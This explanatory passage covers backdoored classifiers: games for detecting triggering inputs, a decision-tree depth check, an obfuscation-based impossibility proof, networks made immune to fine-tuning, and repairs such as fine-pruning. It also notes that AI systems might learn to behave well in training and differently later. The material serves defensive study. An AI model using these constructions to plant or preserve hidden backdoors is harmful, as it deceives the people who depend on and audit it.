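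This covers small decision trees, which classify by asking a short series of questions. For a tree that asks at most three questions, Snoogle's model may be wrong on at most about one input in 2,300. With seven questions, the limit is about two in a million. Every combination of answers must again be equally likely.

The bank needn't trust Snoogle about the model's accuracy, because it can test the model on random labelled records. The assumption about the real labels is harder to check, and the security depends on it. Some assumption is necessary, however. If each correct answer had been set by a coin toss, knowing the answers for other applications would give the bank no information about this one, and no method of querying the model could help.

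A bank that knows its labels are nearly linear could instead fit a linear model itself. With 100 inputs, this takes a few hundred labelled records and less than a second. The defence for linear functions, in its basic form, needs no labelled records. For the larger decision trees, the defence saves computation, since researchers believe that finding the relevant questions from random records alone takes far longer. So the defence is most useful where the bank knows what kind of pattern to expect but can't easily find the pattern itself.

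### Recognising a suspicious input

The bank could also leave the model unchanged and decide whether each application activates a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know the class of functions the model belongs to, such as decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
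2. Chance picks an input *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* at *x*\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw as many more inputs as time allows. The 2022 proofs of undetectable backdoors don't determine who wins this game, because they concern an auditor who has the model but no input that activates the backdoor.

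The attacker must commit to *f* before learning *x*\*. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already treats *x*\* specially and "backdoor" it by making it behave normally there, and the defender would have nothing unusual to detect.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class, and that otherwise no defender can. The VC dimension, the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in a plane can separate some sets of three points in every possible way, but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

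The defender can win by learning the function again. They label a sample of random inputs with the suspect function, learn a new function from them, and use it to predict the output for the input in question. The sample has to be small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and reports a backdoor if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function. With a VC dimension of 100 and one altered input in a million, each sample would contain about 200,000 inputs, and the defender would be wrong at most about 0.15% of the time. The proof uses over a thousand repetitions to reach that error rate, so the defence would be impractical for a bank that couldn't afford to train even one classifier.

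It follows that any class with an efficient learning algorithm also has an efficient defence, provided ε is small enough. The reverse is false, at least if programs can consult a shared random table. Christiano and colleagues built a class of functions whose outputs look like coin tosses. A defender can easily protect this class, even though no one can learn it efficiently.

### Decision trees and general circuits

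For decision trees, the defender follows the application through the tree, counts the questions, and flags the application if there are too many, which doesn't require learning anything.

Suppose every combination of answers is equally likely. A leaf k questions deep then receives 2⁻ᵏ of all applications. If the original tree and the backdoored one disagree on *x*\*, they also disagree on every application that follows the same path as *x*\* through each tree. If those paths contain a and b questions, these applications make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total. If the trees may disagree on at most one application in 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, then a + b is at least 40, so at least one of the paths contains 20 or more questions.

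In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random application reaches a leaf at least 20 questions deep at most 1,000/2²⁰ of the time, or about 0.1%. Since *x*\* was random too, the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. An alarm that goes off at 20 questions therefore catches at least 99.9% of activating inputs and raises false alarms on at most 0.1% of ordinary ones. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

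This is the most practical of the positive results, but it covers only a single tree and evenly spread inputs. Banks more often add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. The proof also depends on *x*\* being chosen at random. A fraudster who can read the original tree and choose which application to submit could pick one that already takes a long path, and the proof would no longer apply. In the bank's case, Snoogle chooses the final application, so the game assumes a weaker attacker than the bank faces. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker pick the input and assume that nature determines the true labels.

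Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for general circuits, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. The attacker's original function is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to give each input a random-looking answer of 0 or 1. To make the backdoored function, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which gives the same answers everywhere except at *x*\*, the input that activates the backdoor, where it reveals nothing about the original answer. The attacker then writes the opposite answer for *x*\* into the program and scrambles it again. The defender has the whole program and *x*\*, but can't feasibly tell whether the answer at *x*\* is the original one.

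The theorem rules out a defence that works for every circuit of reasonable size. It gives much less reason for pessimism about classifiers that people use, because the original function in the proof has no pattern. A loan classifier that answered at random would fail a held-out test, and a bank could refuse obfuscated programs. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallower circuits, which nobody can learn efficiently under standard assumptions.

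They are mainly interested in AI systems that might learn, without a human attacker, to cooperate during training and behave differently later. They find defences based on learning unsatisfying there, since a similar learning process would have produced the problem. They would prefer defences like the one for trees, which look at how the model arrives at its answer. Thomas Read found a counterexample to one simple version, which looks for parts of a circuit in a state that random inputs rarely produce. His formula differs from a harmless one on a single input, yet each of its gates receives every combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs. The defender would have to rewrite the formula before anything looked unusual.

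### Repairing the network

Finally, the bank could change the weights to try to break any backdoor hidden in them. The usual method is fine-tuning on clean data, which takes much less work than training from scratch.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can make any network immune to fine-tuning by gradient descent. The trainer puts three identical copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that outputs the majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two still form a majority. Small changes to the final unit don't change the output, because the copies always agree. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, whatever data and measure of error the bank uses, so fine-tuning changes nothing. The new network gives the same answers as the old one, is about three times as large, and has one extra layer.

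This is a weak threat in practice. An auditor would notice three identical copies and could delete two of them. The proof also relies on units that output only 0 or 1. Such units hardly ever respond to tiny changes in their weights anyway, which is why people train networks with smoother ones. The same paper makes a less general but more worrying observation about the signature backdoor, whose verifier rejects applications without a valid signature. If the verifier ends in a ReLU, it outputs zero on those applications, and the gradient is zero for all its weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary applications would then leave the backdoor unchanged, even in a network that otherwise trains normally.

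Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive gradient descent. The cosine backdoor survives retraining of the final layer, but the bank could also add noise to the first layer. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 on every first-layer weight would shift each feature's response to a key of length 20 by about half a turn. After the bank retrained the final layer, the key would work no better than a random change, though the classifier would be just as fragile as before.

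Experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues showed that some backdoors planted through poisoned data survive further training on clean data better than others.

The two 2026 attacks on ordinary image classifiers also held up against common repairs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports that fine-tuning reduced the trigger's success much more in some settings than in others. It describes fine-tuning as unreliable on its own and recommends more work on defences that don't depend on detection. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* tested three repairs: fine-pruning (removing the parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use, then fine-tuning the rest), limiting the size of the weights, and adding noise to them. None stopped the backdoor without making the network useless.

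It makes sense that fine-pruning fails against the Norwegian attack, because the method assumes that a backdoor occupies parts of the network that have no other function. The attack strengthens a direction that the network already uses to tell two categories apart, so removing that direction also removes the network's ability to classify.

A bank with labelled pictures could go further by discarding the network's final layers and training new ones. Both attacks change only those layers and leave the encoder untouched, so this would remove the planted change however well the attacker had hidden it. Training one or two layers on top of a finished encoder also takes little compute. If the new layers behave like the original ones, the repair would work well against the first attack, whose triggers seldom fooled the untampered networks. It would achieve less against the Norwegian attack, whose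 triggers fooled the untampered networks about half the time and would still do so after a perfect repair.
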